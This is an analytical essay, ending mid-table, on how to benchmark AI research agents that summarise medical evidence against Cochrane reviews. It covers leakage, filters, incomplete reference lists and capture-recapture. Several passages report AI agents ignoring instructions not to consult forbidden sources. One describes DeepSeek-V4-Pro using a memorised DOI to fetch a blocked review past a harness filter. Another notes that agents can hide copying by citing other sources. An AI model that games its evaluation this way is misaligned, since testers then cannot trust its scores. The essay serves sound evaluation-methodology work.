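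Search still matters, because a system can easily miss half the trials and then misreport the other half. A single bad sentence was enough for a log to count as a failure of synthesis, so the figure of 18 doesn't measure the share of missing facts lost at that stage. Jung and colleagues also note that even the stronger models retrieved only part of the evidence, but they don't list this among the retrieval failures. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit lost most of the missing studies during the search.

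### Giving the model the right studies

One way to separate the two problems is to give the model the studies and ask only for the conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called MedEvidence, which pairs 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews with the abstracts or full texts of the relevant studies.

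Each question asks how one treatment compares with another on a single outcome. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. For example, one question asks about stroke prevention in people who receive a device to close a hole in the heart, compared with people who take medicine. It comes with three trials, and the correct answer is "no difference".

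Polzak and colleagues tried to make sure the questions were answerable. They used only reviews with 12 or fewer references, all of them in PubMed with at least an abstract. They kept a question only if studies with usable figures carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. The test is therefore easier than most real reviews, which may include dozens of studies, some of them hard to obtain.

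The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4%. Even the best model therefore got more than a third of the conclusions wrong despite having all the right studies. The reviews dated from 2014 to 2024, so the models may even have seen some of them during training. These results are from May 2025, and far stronger models have appeared since.

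The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They tended to give a definite answer that looked plausible. Scoring only exact matches distinguishes "no difference" from "uncertain effect". These can sound alike, but the first means that the treatment probably doesn't change the outcome, and the second means that nobody knows whether it does.

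Accuracy also fell as the evidence became less certain. Polzak and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of scepticism about weak studies. In a second prompt, they told the models to consider each study's design and population and to grade the evidence, but the pattern remained. Fine-tuning on medical material didn't improve accuracy and usually reduced it.

Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when all the individual studies agreed with the reviewers' answer, and on 41% when none did. This gap is less striking than it looks, because they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed. If the model could get the right answer from every study separately, it is not surprising that it could also do so from all of them together. Pooling can also produce a valid result that no single study shows, because several small trials may each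 be inconclusive while their average is clear.

Later tests support the same conclusion, although they measured different things. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from Cochrane reviews and clinical guidelines. Accuracy was about 90% on structured guideline recommendations but only 60% to 70% on systematic reviews and narrative guidelines. Each doubling of a review's citation count was associated with roughly 30% higher odds of a correct answer. The models may have memorized highly cited reviews better, or those reviews may have clearer findings.

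*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, either from memory or with source material supplied. The models did consistently better with the sources. But when the supplied evidence was factually wrong, every model used it to write a coherent, false conclusion. A model that can't detect a flawed study will therefore repeat its errors.

MedEvidence can't measure omitted outcomes, because its questions always name the outcome. In the knee-pain example, a model might answer correctly when asked whether the drug increases serious bleeding, but not mention bleeding when a patient asks whether the drug works. SciConBench lets the system decide what to report, which is closer to how patients and doctors use these tools.

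### What the scores leave out

SciConBench can also miss an omitted outcome, because reviewers' conclusions are short and may not cover every outcome in the summary-of-findings table. The reviewers in the invented example might conclude only that the drug probably reduces knee pain but may increase serious bleeding. The AI answer would then cover one of two reference facts, so its factual recall would be 50%, although it mentioned only 2 of the 5 outcomes and gave only 1 with the right certainty. Leaving out walking ability or deaths would not lower its recall. A tester can avoid this by using the summary-of-findings table or the main results in the abstract as the reference, as Polzak and colleagues did for their questions.

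Factual precision has the opposite problem, because a true statement about a newer trial or a rare side effect known from other research counts against the answer if the review doesn't contain it. The judge sees only the review's abstract and plain language summary, so it may also reject a statement that appears in the full text. The judge found that 37.2% of the facts in OpenEvidence's answers had no support in the review and 3.0% contradicted it. Many of the unsupported facts may be true, so a factual precision of 58% doesn't mean that 42% of what OpenEvidence wrote was false.

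Neither benchmark scores harms separately. SciConBench gives every fact the same weight, so omitting a call for larger trials lowers an answer's score as much as omitting a dangerous side effect. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a harm could change a reader's decision while barely changing F1. Polzak and colleagues classify their questions by specialty, direction of effect and certainty, but not by whether the outcome is a benefit or a harm, so "higher" could mean more recoveries or more deaths.

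A checklist would make separate scores possible. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used one to test 12 models on summaries of 100 civil rights cases. It compared each model's summary of the court documents with a legal expert's summary on 26 items, such as the filing date, the remedies sought and any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%, and most of the others also omitted more than they invented. Scores for each item showed that models handled filing dates well but often missed settlements, which are rarer and more complicated.

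They have also written a 29-item checklist for medical reviews. For drug trials, a tester could include separate items for serious side effects, deaths, and people who stopped treatment because of side effects, then report recall for those items alone. A checklist can't cover everything. In the legal test, 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that none of the 26 items covered, so Dou and colleagues scored those facts separately.

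## Stopping the system from copying the review

The reference set for a benchmark is usually public, because Cochrane publishes the list of included studies in the review. An AI system that opens the review can copy the list and reach 100% recall without finding any trials itself. Leakage occurs when the system gains access to the review, or to texts that repeat it, during training or while answering.

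Suppose a research agent finds 40% of the trials when it has to search for them, but on half of the questions it comes across the review and copies its list of trials. Its average recall is then 70%. Someone who asks it about a treatment that nobody has reviewed should still expect it to find about 40%.

### How the review reaches the system

A language model's training text may include the review, its abstract, or guidelines and news articles that repeat its conclusions. The model may then give the reviewers' answer from memory. Conclusions are probably easier to memorise than lists of trials, since more texts repeat them.

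A system with web access can also find the review while answering, especially if the tester took the question from the review's title or objective. An earlier version of the review may be almost as useful to copy. French and colleagues, cited by Jung and colleagues, found that most conclusions stay the same when Cochrane updates a review.

A system can combine the two routes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had memorised the DOI of one of the reviews in Jung and colleagues' benchmark, SciConBench, and used it to request the article from Europe PMC, a database of medical papers. The request got past the filter meant to block the review. Jung and colleagues have since closed this gap, but they expect agents to find others.

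### Choosing recent reviews

A model can't have memorised a review that appeared after its training data ended, so Jung and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used recent reviews in their tests.

This defence depends on the developers' stated cutoffs, which may not account for material a model learned from later in its development. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) note this limit in *BioStudyBench*, their test of whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of new biomedical papers from public data. Findings can also circulate before official publication, so Li and colleagues checked when each paper first appeared, including as a preprint, and excluded 95 candidates that had come out too early. For a Cochrane review, the tester would also need to check for an earlier version.

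Recent reviews also have to be replaced with newer ones as models with later training cutoffs come out. The latest cutoff among the eight models in *BioStudyBench* was June 2026, so Li and colleagues could use only papers from July to September 2026. A recent publication date also doesn't prevent a system from finding the review online, since Cochrane puts it on the web the day it comes out.

Models can also guess a conclusion they have never seen. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cutoff. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Even so, when a paper had found an effect, GPT-6 Sol correctly predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. When a paper had found no effect, it was right only 16% of the time.

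Guessing can also raise factual recall, although it isn't leakage. It matters less for recall of studies, because a system has to name the trials. A tester can estimate how much a model knows or guesses by also running it without web access.

### Telling the system not to look

The simplest way to stop a system from copying a review it finds online is to tell it to ignore the review. Claude didn't always follow such an instruction in Liu and colleagues' test, and Jung and colleagues saw agents retrieve the reviewers' conclusions after being told not to.

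*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on a different task. The researchers asked AI research agents to write articles on 100 subjects and compared them with Wikipedia's articles, which the agents were forbidden to use. Perplexity's agent still cited the forbidden article for 33.8% of its statements, and an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro did so for 23.4%. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's o3 agent and zero for Grok and Doubao.

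Before measuring how many of Wikipedia's facts each agent had covered, Wang and colleagues removed the statements that cited the forbidden article. This catches only copying that an agent discloses. An agent that read the article but cited the sources in its footnotes instead would have a leakage rate of zero. A low rate may therefore reflect an agent's citation habits as much as its compliance with the ban.

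### Blocking the review with a filter

A filter is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the system's cooperation. Jung and colleagues built one called SciConHarness, which controls everything a model receives from the web:

1. The model sends a request to one of three tools: a Google search, a search for passages in open-access papers, or a browser that fetches a web page.
2. The filter checks what the tool returns. It removes search results from the Cochrane database's web addresses, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, and anything published after the review.
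3. For web pages, it removes content that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.
4. The model reads what is left and either makes another request or writes its conclusion.

A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, also summarises web pages because the full text could exceed what some models can read at once. This saves money too, but the summary may omit a trial mentioned on the page.

Jung and colleagues measured the filter's errors by checking 150 tool outputs by hand, 75 that it had blocked and 75 that it had let through. Five of the blocked outputs were harmless, and two of those let through were leaks, giving a precision of 93.3% and a recall of 97.2%. The filter caught every copy of the review itself, and both leaks came from indirect sources, such as news coverage of the review.

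If 2 in 75 of the outputs that pass the filter contain a leak, and leaks are independent, an agent that reads ten of these outputs has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two cases, and a news story reveals far less than the review does. But because an agent may read many outputs, a recall of 97% doesn't mean that 97% of its answers are free of leakage. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that earlier versions of a review, which may have different titles, can also get through the filter.

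Filtering out pages that contain the word "Cochrane" can also hide legitimate evidence that a person would be free to use. A trial report may cite an older Cochrane review in its introduction, and many other systematic reviews mention Cochrane's tool for assessing bias.

Li and colleagues found that databases sometimes give 1 January as the date when they know only the year of publication, so a paper from September 2026 could pass a filter that allows nothing after June. Their tools therefore check each record's date again before returning it, remove links to later papers that cite it, and block the original study by its identifiers and web addresses. The researchers also switched off general web search. None of the 8,071 records the tools returned was dated after the cutoff, but such a restricted system is quite unlike the chatbots most people use.

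Testers can't always install their own filter. Perplexity's agents use their own search, so Jung and colleagues had to rely on Perplexity's filtering options. They call this a "best-effort" solution and warn that the results may not be perfectly comparable.

### Open and blocked access compared

Jung and colleagues ran eight models and agents on the same reviews with and without the filter. They also ran three of the models with no web access.

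| System | F1, no web | F1, open | F1, blocked | Factual recall, open | Factual recall, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 | 48.3% | 34.2% |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 | 38.6% | 29.8% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 | 36.3% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 40.9% | 32.9% |
| Sonar Deep Research, 100 reviews | – | 0.351 | 0.237 | 39.6% | 24.3% |
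| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 | 44.6% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 | 22.2% | 20.6% |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 | 17.8% | 16.8% |

F1 fell for every system, by between 0.020 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.172 for Sonar Reasoning Pro. The best system, o3-deep-research, dropped by about a third, from 0.508 to 0.337.

Blocking the reviews also changed the ranking. Sonar Reasoning Pro fell from third to sixth on F1, although it was one of the two Perplexity systems with a different filter. o3-deep-research had the highest factual recall with open access, but GPT-5.1 overtook it after blocking. Someone who relied on the open-access results could therefore choose the wrong system for questions without a published review.

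Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the performance with open access comes from retrieving the review. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this. Its F1 was 0.091 higher with open access than with no web access, and the filter removed nearly all of that gain. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse with filtered access than with no web access. GPT-5.1's drop came from lower precision, as its factual recall was slightly higher with filtered access.

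However, the fall in F1 isn't an exact measure of copying. Some of it may come from losing legitimate sources, which would make copying look more important than it is. Leaks that got past the filter would have the opposite effect. A tester could estimate the first problem by running a third condition that removes the same number of unrelated pages. If scores fell nearly as much, copying could not be the main explanation.

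### Checking the logs afterwards

When a tester can't block the review, the remaining option is to check whether the system found it. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TaxoBench* for seven research agents that had to find the papers cited in 72 expert surveys of research on language models. Across 504 runs, they counted 119 retrievals of the survey that served as the standard.

Qwen's agent accounted for 77 of the 119. Each agent had only 72 runs, so Qwen must have listed some surveys more than once. Yet it found only 4.4% of the papers that the experts cited, and its recall would have been far higher if it had copied the reference lists. The best agent, o3, found 20.9% and listed the source survey only four times. At least for agents of that generation, finding the source survey did not mean using its reference list.

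Zhang and colleagues also removed the 119 retrievals and found that recall didn't change. It couldn't have changed, because a survey isn't on its own list of cited papers. The check doesn't show whether an agent took other papers from the survey. The audit also covered only the papers the agents listed in their answers, so it would miss an agent that copied from a survey without listing it.

In a later test, Zhang and colleagues replaced each survey's title with a neutral description of the topic and told three newer agents not to copy existing surveys. Recall was between 20.9% and 25.1%. These agents listed 66 to 171 papers per survey, compared with 35 for o3, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher recall mainly to the longer lists. Researchers testing AI summaries against systematic reviews could easily reword their questions too, since searching for a review's exact title leads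 straight to the review.

Full logs give much better evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied multiple-choice and short-answer medical questions whose answers are available online. They went through the searches and web pages of an open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and distinguished three kinds of leakage:

- a search result whose address points to the benchmark or a site that hosts exam questions;
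- a page that contains the question but not the answer;
- a page that contains both.

Only the last of these reliably helped. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, the agent's answer was correct in 8% of cases at the step where it found the leaked answer and in 90% at the next step. The 8% is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong if it hadn't yet answered. Pages with only the question had a smaller and less consistent effect. An audit that only counts suspicious web addresses can therefore exaggerate the problem.

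It can also miss leaks on sites the tester didn't think to include. Wang and colleagues used a language model to flag pages that revealed the answer. On a smaller set of questions that people had also checked, the model found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

The agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older benchmark, but to less than 1% in a newer one. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate seems too high, because the agent found leaked answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have raised its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The 4% appears to come from comparing the agent's accuracy on all the questions with its accuracy on those without suspicious search results, and the two groups may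 differ in difficulty.

Commercial agents are harder to audit because they don't reveal their full searches. Wang and colleagues checked the pages that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited and found both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. The agent scored 99% with web access and 97% without, so the leaks can't have made much difference. It may have learned the answers in training, in which case neither score would reliably measure its ability.

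Restricting a system to scholarly sources isn't enough, either. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed articles. Cochrane reviews are in PubMed too, so a system that searches only PubMed could still find the answer.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by collecting the AI answers before the review is published, much as Cochrane's CESAR trial does for screening. They then have to wait for the reviewers to finish, and an earlier version of the review may still be available to the system.

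### When finding the review is the right answer

When a patient asks whether a treatment works, a system serves them well by finding the Cochrane review and reporting it accurately, as a doctor would. From this point of view, a blocked test penalises sensible behaviour and removes the best available source, along with newer studies that could improve the answer.

An open test, in which the system can access the published review, is suitable for predicting how well it will answer questions that Cochrane has already covered. The tester should also check whether the system found the current version of the review and reported it correctly. Jung and colleagues ran only open tests on Google's AI Overview and AI Mode and on OpenEvidence. Even when o3-deep-research could access the reviews, it scored far lower than it would have by copying the reviewers' conclusions.

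A team starting a review on a new subject needs the result obtained with blocking, because there will be no finished list for the system to find. For a team updating an old review, blocking everything from Cochrane would be too strict because, as Jung and colleagues point out, human reviewers also build on the previous version. The tester could allow that version and measure recall only for the trials added since.

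## When the review's own list is incomplete or disputed

Blocking access to the review stops an AI system from copying the list of included studies, but the list may still be wrong. Reviewers miss some eligible studies, include some that don't qualify, and don't cover trials published after their search ended. A tester who treats the list as the truth will penalise a system for finding a trial that the reviewers missed, and will give full marks to a system that misses the same trials.

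### Errors in published lists

Reviewers' searches miss some eligible papers, as Lau and Golder found, and reviewers also make mistakes after the search. Ford and colleagues repeated the screening for eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome and found that six had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35.

Trials wrongly included in a review can make recall look too low. Suppose a review lists 20 trials, 2 of which don't qualify, and an AI system cites 14 of the 18 eligible trials and neither of the others. Its measured recall is 70%, but it found 78% of the eligible trials.

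A trial can also stop belonging on the review's list because a journal retracts it after the review comes out. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) reports that removing retracted trials from the meta-analyses that contained them caused the result to gain or lose statistical significance in 16% of those meta-analyses. An AI system is right to ignore a retracted trial, but its recall score falls if the trial is still on the list, so testers should check their reference sets for retractions.

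### How often two teams agree

Two careful teams can apply the same criteria differently, even when neither makes an outright error. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021), in *The REPRISE project*, planned to measure this by having one team repeat each of 30 reviews and 15 teams repeat each of two others. The project ended up repeating ten reviews, the only ones among the 300 in Nguyen and colleagues' survey that met its conditions. These included full search strategies, record counts and data for each study, and no more than ten studies in the first meta-analysis, so the ten reviews were better documented than most.

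Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, ran the searches again. They could compare the number of records with the original for 43 searches. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of them, and the other's did in 21. The two specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches. They attributed the discrepancies mainly to syntax errors, limits that the reviewers hadn't reported, and differences between database platforms. A search can return 10% fewer records and still find every eligible trial, so these figures don't show how many studies were missed.

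The screening results are closer to what a tester needs. Two other researchers read the 185 full texts that the original reviewers had included or listed as excluded, and judged which belonged in each review's first meta-analysis without knowing the reviewers' decisions. They disagreed with the reviewers on only 13 papers (7%), but most of the 185 were ineligible and easy to agree about. The two teams agreed on accepting about 40 papers, while the researchers rejected 7 that the reviewers had accepted and accepted 6 that the reviewers had rejected.

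If an AI system had made these decisions, its recall against the reviewers' lists would be about 85% and its precision about 87%. The replicators could not have missed any studies in the search or at the abstract stage, and they had the review's criteria. A chatbot given a one-sentence question has far less information, so 100% is not a realistic target.

After seeing the original decisions, the replicators changed their minds about 10 of the 13 disputed papers and stood by their judgement on 3. The REPRISE team traced 4 of the disagreements to incomplete or incorrect criteria that its own coordinator had passed on, 4 to unclear criteria in the published reviews, and 3 to the replicators' mistakes. It couldn't explain the other 2.

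Incomplete reporting also made it harder to replicate a whole review. In *The 2-week systematic review (2weekSR) method was successfully blind-replicated by another team* (2024), three reviewers using automation tools reached the same conclusions as the original review. However, they did not fully reproduce any of its seven outcomes, mainly because the original report left out information that reporting guidelines don't require.

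### The extra studies that otto-SR found

Cao, Arora, Cento and colleagues (2025) report a much larger disagreement in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint they have since revised. Their workflow, otto-SR, uses language models to screen citations, extract data and judge the risk of bias. They ran it on the 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane database, which had 146,276 citations to screen. They found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it.

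Cao and colleagues updated the Cochrane reviews as well as reproducing them, so some of the 50 or so extra studies may have appeared after the Cochrane reviewers stopped searching. If all of them did, the original lists could have been complete, but if none did, the lists held only 56% of the eligible studies that otto-SR's team knew about.

The revised abstract doesn't say how many of the extra studies predate the original searches. The earlier abstract, on otto-SR's project page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports a median of 2 eligible studies per review that were "likely missed by the original authors", with the middle half of reviews between 1 and 6.5. Across 12 reviews, that median and those quartiles imply at least 35 missed studies in total. If "missed" means that the reviewers could have found these studies, and the revised count of 114 includes them,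 then most of the extra studies were available at the time and the lists were at most about 65% complete.

That would be a remarkably poor record for Cochrane reviews, and the preprint's test of human screeners doesn't account for it. Graduate-level researchers screened 32,357 citations for five reviews and kept 81.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included. (otto-SR kept 96.7%.) Losing studies at that rate would leave a list about 82% complete, not 65%. Cao and colleagues' searches may have retrieved studies that the reviewers' searches hadn't, or their judges may have applied the criteria more loosely.

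According to the revised abstract, two people reviewed every discrepancy. The abstract doesn't identify them or mention any check by the original authors. Such a check would be useful because, in REPRISE, 5 of the 6 papers that the replicators accepted and the original reviewers had rejected turned out to be ineligible once the replicators learned more about the review. Somebody who judges extra studies from the published criteria alone may therefore count too many as eligible.

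Justin Clark of Bond University criticised the first version of the preprint for a different reason. He told *Nature*, in a story excerpted by Price (2025) in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review". The revised version adds a third task, assessing the risk of bias, but otto-SR still doesn't search for studies. It starts with citations that somebody uploads, so it can't find a trial that every search missed, and even 114 may be too low.

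Cao and colleagues have also toned down their claims. They credited otto-SR with "superhuman performance" in the earlier abstract, and Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 still used the phrase, but the revised preprint abstract doesn't. Outsiders have had little chance to test the claim. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes the tool as unreleased as of 2026, and the page's compiler wrote in July 2025 that it couldn't be assessed without access.

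### Testing a system on trials that a review lacks

In *DeepEvidence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify studies missing from older versions of Cochrane reviews. They chose reviews whose conclusions had changed between versions and listed the studies that appeared only in the newer version. The agent received the updated review's objectives and eligibility criteria and, where available, the older list of studies. It had to propose up to 30 trials to add.

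Their own agent, DeepEvidence, searches biomedical databases that link drugs, diseases, genes and papers. They compared it with two general biomedical agents, Biomni and ToolUniverse, running on the same model (GPT-5), and with language models that could search PubMed.

| System | Reviews where it found at least one new trial | Average recall of the new trials |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEvidence | 90% | 44.1% |
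| Biomni | 50% | 30.2% |
| ToolUniverse | 15% | 5.1% |
| Language models with PubMed search | 10% | 2.7% |

The first column makes the systems look better than they are, because one correct trial among 30 proposals is enough to count as a success. Every figure in it is a multiple of 5%, so the test may have covered as few as 20 reviews. Even the best agent missed more than half of the new trials.

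A trial can be new to a review because it came out after the last search, because the reviewers had overlooked it, or because it became eligible when they changed the criteria. Wang and colleagues don't separate these cases in their scores. A team updating a review needs all of these trials, but someone testing whether an agent can catch the reviewers' mistakes needs the score for overlooked trials alone.

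The newer version can also miss trials, and a trial that both versions overlooked counts against the agent that finds it. Leakage is another concern, because DeepEvidence explores systematic reviews and follows their references. If it could open the updated review, it could take the new trials from there.

### Correcting recall for an incomplete list

Some simple algebra shows how much an incomplete list can distort recall. Let *c* be the share of all eligible studies that the list holds. Let *a* be the share of the listed studies that the AI system finds, which is its measured recall, and *b* the share of the unlisted ones. If there are *N* eligible studies, the system finds *caN* of those on the list and (1 − *c*)*bN* of the rest. Dividing by *N* gives:

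- true recall = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*

If the list is 80% complete, and the system finds 90% of the listed studies but only 30% of the unlisted ones, its true recall is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, so the measured 90% is 12 percentage points too high. If the list were 95% complete, true recall would be 87%. If it were 56% complete, the lowest estimate for the 12 Cochrane reviews, true recall would be 64%.

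If *a* and *b* are equal, the missing studies don't affect recall, however many there are. For most chatbots, *b* is probably lower than *a*, which makes measured recall too high. Studies that reviewers overlook are likely to be obscure, and the chatbots in Liu and colleagues' test tended to miss small trials. But a tool that covers different databases could do better on the unlisted studies than on the listed ones.

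The gap can also change which system looks best. Suppose a second system finds 80% of the listed studies and 80% of the unlisted ones. It scores 10 points lower than the first against the list. But if the list is 80% complete, the second system's true recall is 80% and the first's is 78%.

A tester who knows *c* but not *b* can still set limits on true recall. The lower limit is *ca*, when the system finds none of the unlisted studies, and the upper limit is *ca* + (1 − *c*), when it finds them all. In the example, these limits are 72% and 92%. Narrowing them takes some evidence about the unlisted studies.

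### Judging the extra citations

The easiest source of such evidence is the AI answers. They often cite studies that are on neither of the review's lists, as in Liu and colleagues' test, but most of these may well be ineligible. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit kept 121 papers that weren't in the original reviews, and only 11 (9%) qualified. The 22 rejected papers on vaping included four protocols, four papers that weren't systematic reviews, three that weren't available in English, and a preprint of a review already on the list. A tester who gave Elicit credit for every plausible-looking extra paper would have greatly overstated its precision.

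To judge the extras fairly, two people should apply the review's full criteria without knowing which system cited each study. Mixing in some studies that the reviewers included and some that they rejected keeps the judges from assuming that every study is an extra. The judges' decisions on these known studies also show how closely they follow the reviewers' reading of the criteria. Where the judges disagree, or the criteria are vague, the tester can ask the original reviewers, as Lau and Golder did. The judges should also record whether each eligible extra was available on the date of the last search, to separate studies the review missed from newer ones.

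### Pooling the finds of several systems

The studies a system finds beyond the review's list can't show how many unlisted studies it misses. The tester knows about them only because the system found them, so the system's recall for them is always 100%. Adding Elicit's four extra fertility papers to both its own total and the reference set raised its recall from 67% to 69% but gave no new information about what it missed.

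Pooling addresses this by combining the review's list with every eligible study that any of the systems finds. In an invented example, a review lists 20 trials. System A finds 15 of them and 4 other eligible trials. System B finds 12 of them and 3 other eligible trials, one of which A also found. The pool contains the 20 listed trials and 6 others, for a total of 26. Recall against the pool is 73% for A (19 of 26) and 58% for B (15 of 26).

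Each system still gets credit for extras that only it found. A fairer estimate of *b* for system A is the share of B's extras that A also found, which is 1 of 3, or 33%. For B, it is 1 of A's 4, or 25%. These estimates are very rough because the numbers are so small, so a real test would need to combine extras from many reviews.

A fixed pool also tends to underrate later systems that find different studies from their predecessors. Suppose a third system, C, finds 15 of the listed trials and 3 eligible ones that nobody had found before. Scored against the old pool, it gets 15 of 26, or 58%. If the tester has the 3 extras judged and adds them to the pool, C gets 18 of 29 (62%) and A falls to 66%. Testers therefore need to judge new extras each time they add a system.

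Pools work best when the systems search in different ways. The chatbots in Liu and colleagues' test missed many of the same studies, so a librarian's database search or a tool with a different index would probably add more to a pool than another chatbot.

### Estimating what every search missed

Pooling can't reveal a study that nobody found. Capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist might catch and mark 48, release them, and later catch 36, of which 32 have marks. The second catch included two-thirds of the marked fish (32 of 48). If it also included two-thirds of all the fish, there are 54 in the lake.

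These are the numbers from Lau and Golder's fertility case. The Cochrane review had 48 papers, Elicit found 36 eligible ones, and 32 were in both. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the sizes of the two sets and *m* the number they share:

- estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 48 × 36 / 32 = 54

The review and Elicit together found 52 papers, so the estimate implies that about two more exist. Lau and Golder didn't make this calculation, but their counts allow it for all four reviews.

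| Review | Papers in the review | Eligible papers found by Elicit | In both | Known in total | Estimated total | Estimated completeness of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 56 | 16 | 14 | 58 | 64 | 88% |
| Physical activity | 50 | 13 | 12 | 51 | 54 | 92% |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 | 52 | 54 | 89% |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 16 | 12 | 45 | 55 | 75% |

The last column averages 86%, compared with the 94.5% that Lau and Golder report for the original reviews when measured against only the known papers. Where the overlap is small, one eligibility decision can change the estimate a lot. If one of the four extra papers on breast reconstruction didn't qualify, the estimated total for that review would fall from 55 to 51.

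The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a study found by the first is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Literature searches are rarely independent, because both tend to find large English-language trials in well-known journals and miss small trials in obscure ones. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimated total is too low.

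Suppose there are 100 eligible studies, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Two searches each find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for a total of 60 each. On average, both searches find 40.5 of the easy studies (0.9 × 0.9 × 50) and 4.5 of the hard ones (0.3 × 0.3 × 50), giving an overlap of 45. The estimated number of eligible studies is then 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, which is 20 too low.

Leakage makes this worse. If an AI system copies all its studies from the review, every study it finds is in both sets, and the formula gives a total equal to the number of studies on the review's list. The list then looks complete no matter how many studies it is missing.

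Two searches can also overlap less than chance would suggest, which pushes the estimate up. All four of Elicit's extra fertility papers were outside MEDLINE and Embase, the reviewers' main databases, so the two searches partly covered different sources. But the reviewers also searched other databases and trial registries, and both searches probably favoured studies that were easy to find, which pushes the estimate down. For most pairs of searches, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

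Capture-recapture also can't correct the recall of a system that supplied one of the two sets. Elicit found 32 of the 48 listed fertility papers and 36 of the estimated total of 54, both 67%. The two figures must match because the method assumes that Elicit finds the same share of unlisted papers as of listed ones. Testing that assumption requires eligible papers from a source other than Elicit or the original review, such as a third search system or a later update of the review.

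## Whether the missing trials change the answer

Recall counts every trial equally, so it can't show whether the missing trials would have changed the answer. Two answers can each cite 60% of the trials in a complete reference set and still give quite different impressions of how well a drug works.

A hypothetical review includes ten equally precise trials of a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. Each trial reports an odds ratio, which is the odds of a heart attack with the drug divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. Reviewers average the logarithms of odds ratios because halving and doubling the odds are then equally far from no effect. Six trials have a log odds ratio of −0.40 (an odds ratio of 0.67). The other four have a log odds ratio of 0, which means no effect. The average of all ten is −0.24, which gives a pooled odds ratio of 0.79.

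An AI answer cites five of the six favourable trials and one of the four null ones, so its recall is 60%. The cited trials have an average log odds ratio of −0.33, which is an odds ratio of 0.72. If 100 in 1,000 people would have a heart attack without the drug, it would prevent about 20 of those heart attacks based on all ten trials, but about 26 based on the cited trials alone.

The omissions can also make the drug's benefit look better established. Suppose each trial's log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio is then 0.61 to 1.01 for all ten trials, which includes 1 (no effect), but 0.52 to 0.99 for the six cited trials. Omitting trials makes the result statistically significant here, although having less data usually makes significance harder to reach.

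An AI system could also make this choice by luck. There are 210 ways to pick six trials from ten.

| Favourable trials cited | Null trials cited | Ways to choose them | Chance if random | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 | 11.4% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 90 | 42.9% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 80 | 38.1% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 7.1% | 0.88 |

A system that omitted trials at random would cite at least five favourable ones in 25 of the 210 cases, or about 12%. One review therefore can't prove that a system prefers favourable trials.

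### Comparing cited and omitted trials

A tester can check whether the system tends to cite some kinds of trials over others by comparing the trials it cited with those it omitted. This requires many reviews and the results of every trial they include, which Cochrane publishes along with details such as sample size and funding.

| Feature | What to compare | Why a difference might arise without a preference for good news |
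|---|---|---|
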